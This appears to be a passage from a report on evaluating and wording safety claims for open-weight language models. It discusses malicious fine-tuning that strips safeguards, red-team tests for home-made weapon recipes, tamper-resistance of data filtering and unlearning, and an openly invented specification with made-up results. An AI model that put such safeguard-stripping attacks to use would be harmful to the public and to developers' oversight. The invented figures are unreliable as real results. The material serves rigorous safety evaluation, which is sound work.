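The stated aim for Apertus goes well beyond the result. The testers examined chemical, radiological and explosive weapons that someone might make at home, and left out biological and nuclear ones as too difficult for such an attacker. The edited models produced realistic-looking recipes, but none was sufficient for assembly at home or went beyond what is available on the web. This supports a claim about the cases they tried, but doesn't establish that the models lack dangerous capabilities. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 56.9 per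 cent on WMDP, where guessing would give about 25 per cent. Test-taking tricks may explain some of that score, but probably not all of it.

One of the Apertus comparisons is a good example for other developers. In tests on requests related to sexual abuse, the researchers compared their edited model with other edited models of the same size. All the models had received the same kind of attack, so the comparison didn't favour any of them.

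Meta publishes detailed scores but assumes a weak adversary who is not an expert in developing language models, so it left out malicious fine-tuning. Its model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges on the Cybench benchmark, while the three public models solved 7, 10 and 11. With 40 challenges, the margin of error on a score of 25 per cent is about 13 percentage points, so these results can't show whether Meta's model is slightly better or worse than the others.

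That assumption is risky for public weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. It points out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A developer who releases weights should therefore assume that even ordinary users may have a version stripped by the most skilled attackers.

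### A completed specification

The specification below makes a removal claim for the bilingual model. It is new, and all its numbers are invented.

| Entry | Completed text |
|---|---|
| Intervention | The developer trained the original model O to unlearn Korean, mixed its weights with random noise, and repaired it by distillation. The result is T. |
| Claim | Removal of Korean. A model passes test K if it supplies the missing word in at least 60 per cent of 500 unseen Korean sentences. |
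| Reference | R is a model of the same size, trained from new random weights on O's one billion tokens of English and no Korean. |
| Access and budget | The adversary has the weights, 1 exaFLOP of computing and 1 million tokens of Korean, including any Korean in prompts. It may use any method and may know any secret the developer knows. The simulator may use 0.05 exaFLOPs more. |
| Permitted tests | Outside examiners choose the attacks. Only a pass or fail on K counts, and the examiners write its sentences after the developer has fixed T. |
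| Bound | The adversary passes at most 5 percentage points more often with T than the simulator does with R. |
| Utility clause | On 1,000 unseen English sentences, T's average score is at most 2 points below R's. |
| Conditions of use | The claim holds until 31 December 2027, while no other model that knows Korean is available to the attacker. It lapses if the developer changes T or releases another model made from O. |

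Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so 1 exaFLOP is enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on the million tokens more than 1,600 times. The amount of Korean text therefore limits this adversary, and allowing more computing would probably change little. A developer who expects attackers to have 100 million tokens would need to make and test a different claim.

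The examiners first try attacks on 20 practice models of each kind and choose the best attack for T and the best for R. They then run these attacks on 400 new models of each kind, because an attack's success on the models used to select it would overstate how well it works. The results support the claim if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies at or below 5 points, and count against it if the whole interval lies above 5. Otherwise, the results are inconclusive.

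| | T passes | R passes | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) | English score, T and R | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 400 | 40 of 400 | 0 (−4.2 to 4.2) | 70.6 and 71.3 | Supports the claim |
| B | 120 of 400 | 40 of 400 | 20 (14.6 to 25.4) | 70.9 and 71.3 | Refutes the claim |
| C | 56 of 400 | 40 of 400 | 4 (−0.5 to 8.5) | 70.8 and 71.3 | Undecided |

In outcome A, T can still learn Korean a tenth of the time, but so can a model never trained on Korean. In outcome C, the measured gap is within the limit, but the true gap could be well above it. If the true gap were 4 points, the examiners would need about 8,000 models of each kind to show that it was below 5. To raise the limit to 10 after seeing the result, the developer would have to announce a new claim and test it on new models.

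Outcomes A and B both depend on how well the examiners searched for attacks. A better attack on T could overturn A, and a better attack on R could overturn B. The specification should therefore give the developer a fixed period, say 60 days, to answer a refutation with a stronger attack on R, and the claim should fail if the developer can't produce one.

This procedure is affordable only for small models. At the prices that Maiwald and colleagues report, training 400 reference models of this size would cost about 800 dollars. Training 400 as large as those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 30 million dollars. A developer of a large model would have to run the procedure on small copies and disclose that it had done so.

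### Wordings to distrust

Claims often grow stronger as people summarise them. The research team's online summary of *Deep Ignorance* claims tamper-resistance but not tamper-robustness, because the team doesn't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good training data. All the models improved on WMDP after fine-tuning, though the filtered ones remained noticeably worse than the rest. In a news release on the study, the University of Oxford (2025) wrote that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The filtered models' improvement on WMDP contradicts this.

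Such wording can influence decisions. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights, but the institute found the protection in protein models "not necessarily durable".

The word "cannot" misleads in a different way. Tse and colleagues write that a capability a model never learned "cannot be reactivated" by a user. This is narrowly true, since there is nothing to reactivate, but a user may still be able to teach the model the capability with little effort. Ratios also mislead if the reader doesn't see the two numbers being compared.

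The replacements below use published results where they exist. The first uses outcome A from the invented example. Square brackets mark figures the developer would have to supply.

| Wording | A sentence that could replace it |
|---|---|
| "We removed the model's Korean." | "With 1 million tokens of Korean and 1 exaFLOP of computing, the best attacks we found made 40 of 400 treated models and 40 of 400 English-only models pass test K." |
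| "The capability cannot be reactivated." | "Users would have to teach the model the missing capability, which cost 47 to 79 dollars for the largest protein model tested." |
| "The safeguard is robust." | "After fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of papers on biological threats, the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered model on WMDP's biology questions." |
| "Our method is 20 times as resistant." | "At one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to match the unfiltered model's error on medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone." |
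| "The model adds no material risk." | "On [date], after fine-tuning with [budget], our model scored at most [number] points above the best public model given the same fine-tuning on [named tests]." |
| "Tests confirmed the absence of dangerous capabilities." | "In [number] attempts in five languages, testers obtained no weapon recipe that was sufficient for assembly at home or went beyond what the web offers." |
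| "The model refuses harmful requests." | "With its weights unaltered, the model scored 78.0 per cent on FORTRESS's adversarial prompts and 95.9 per cent on its benign ones. We make no claim about altered copies." |
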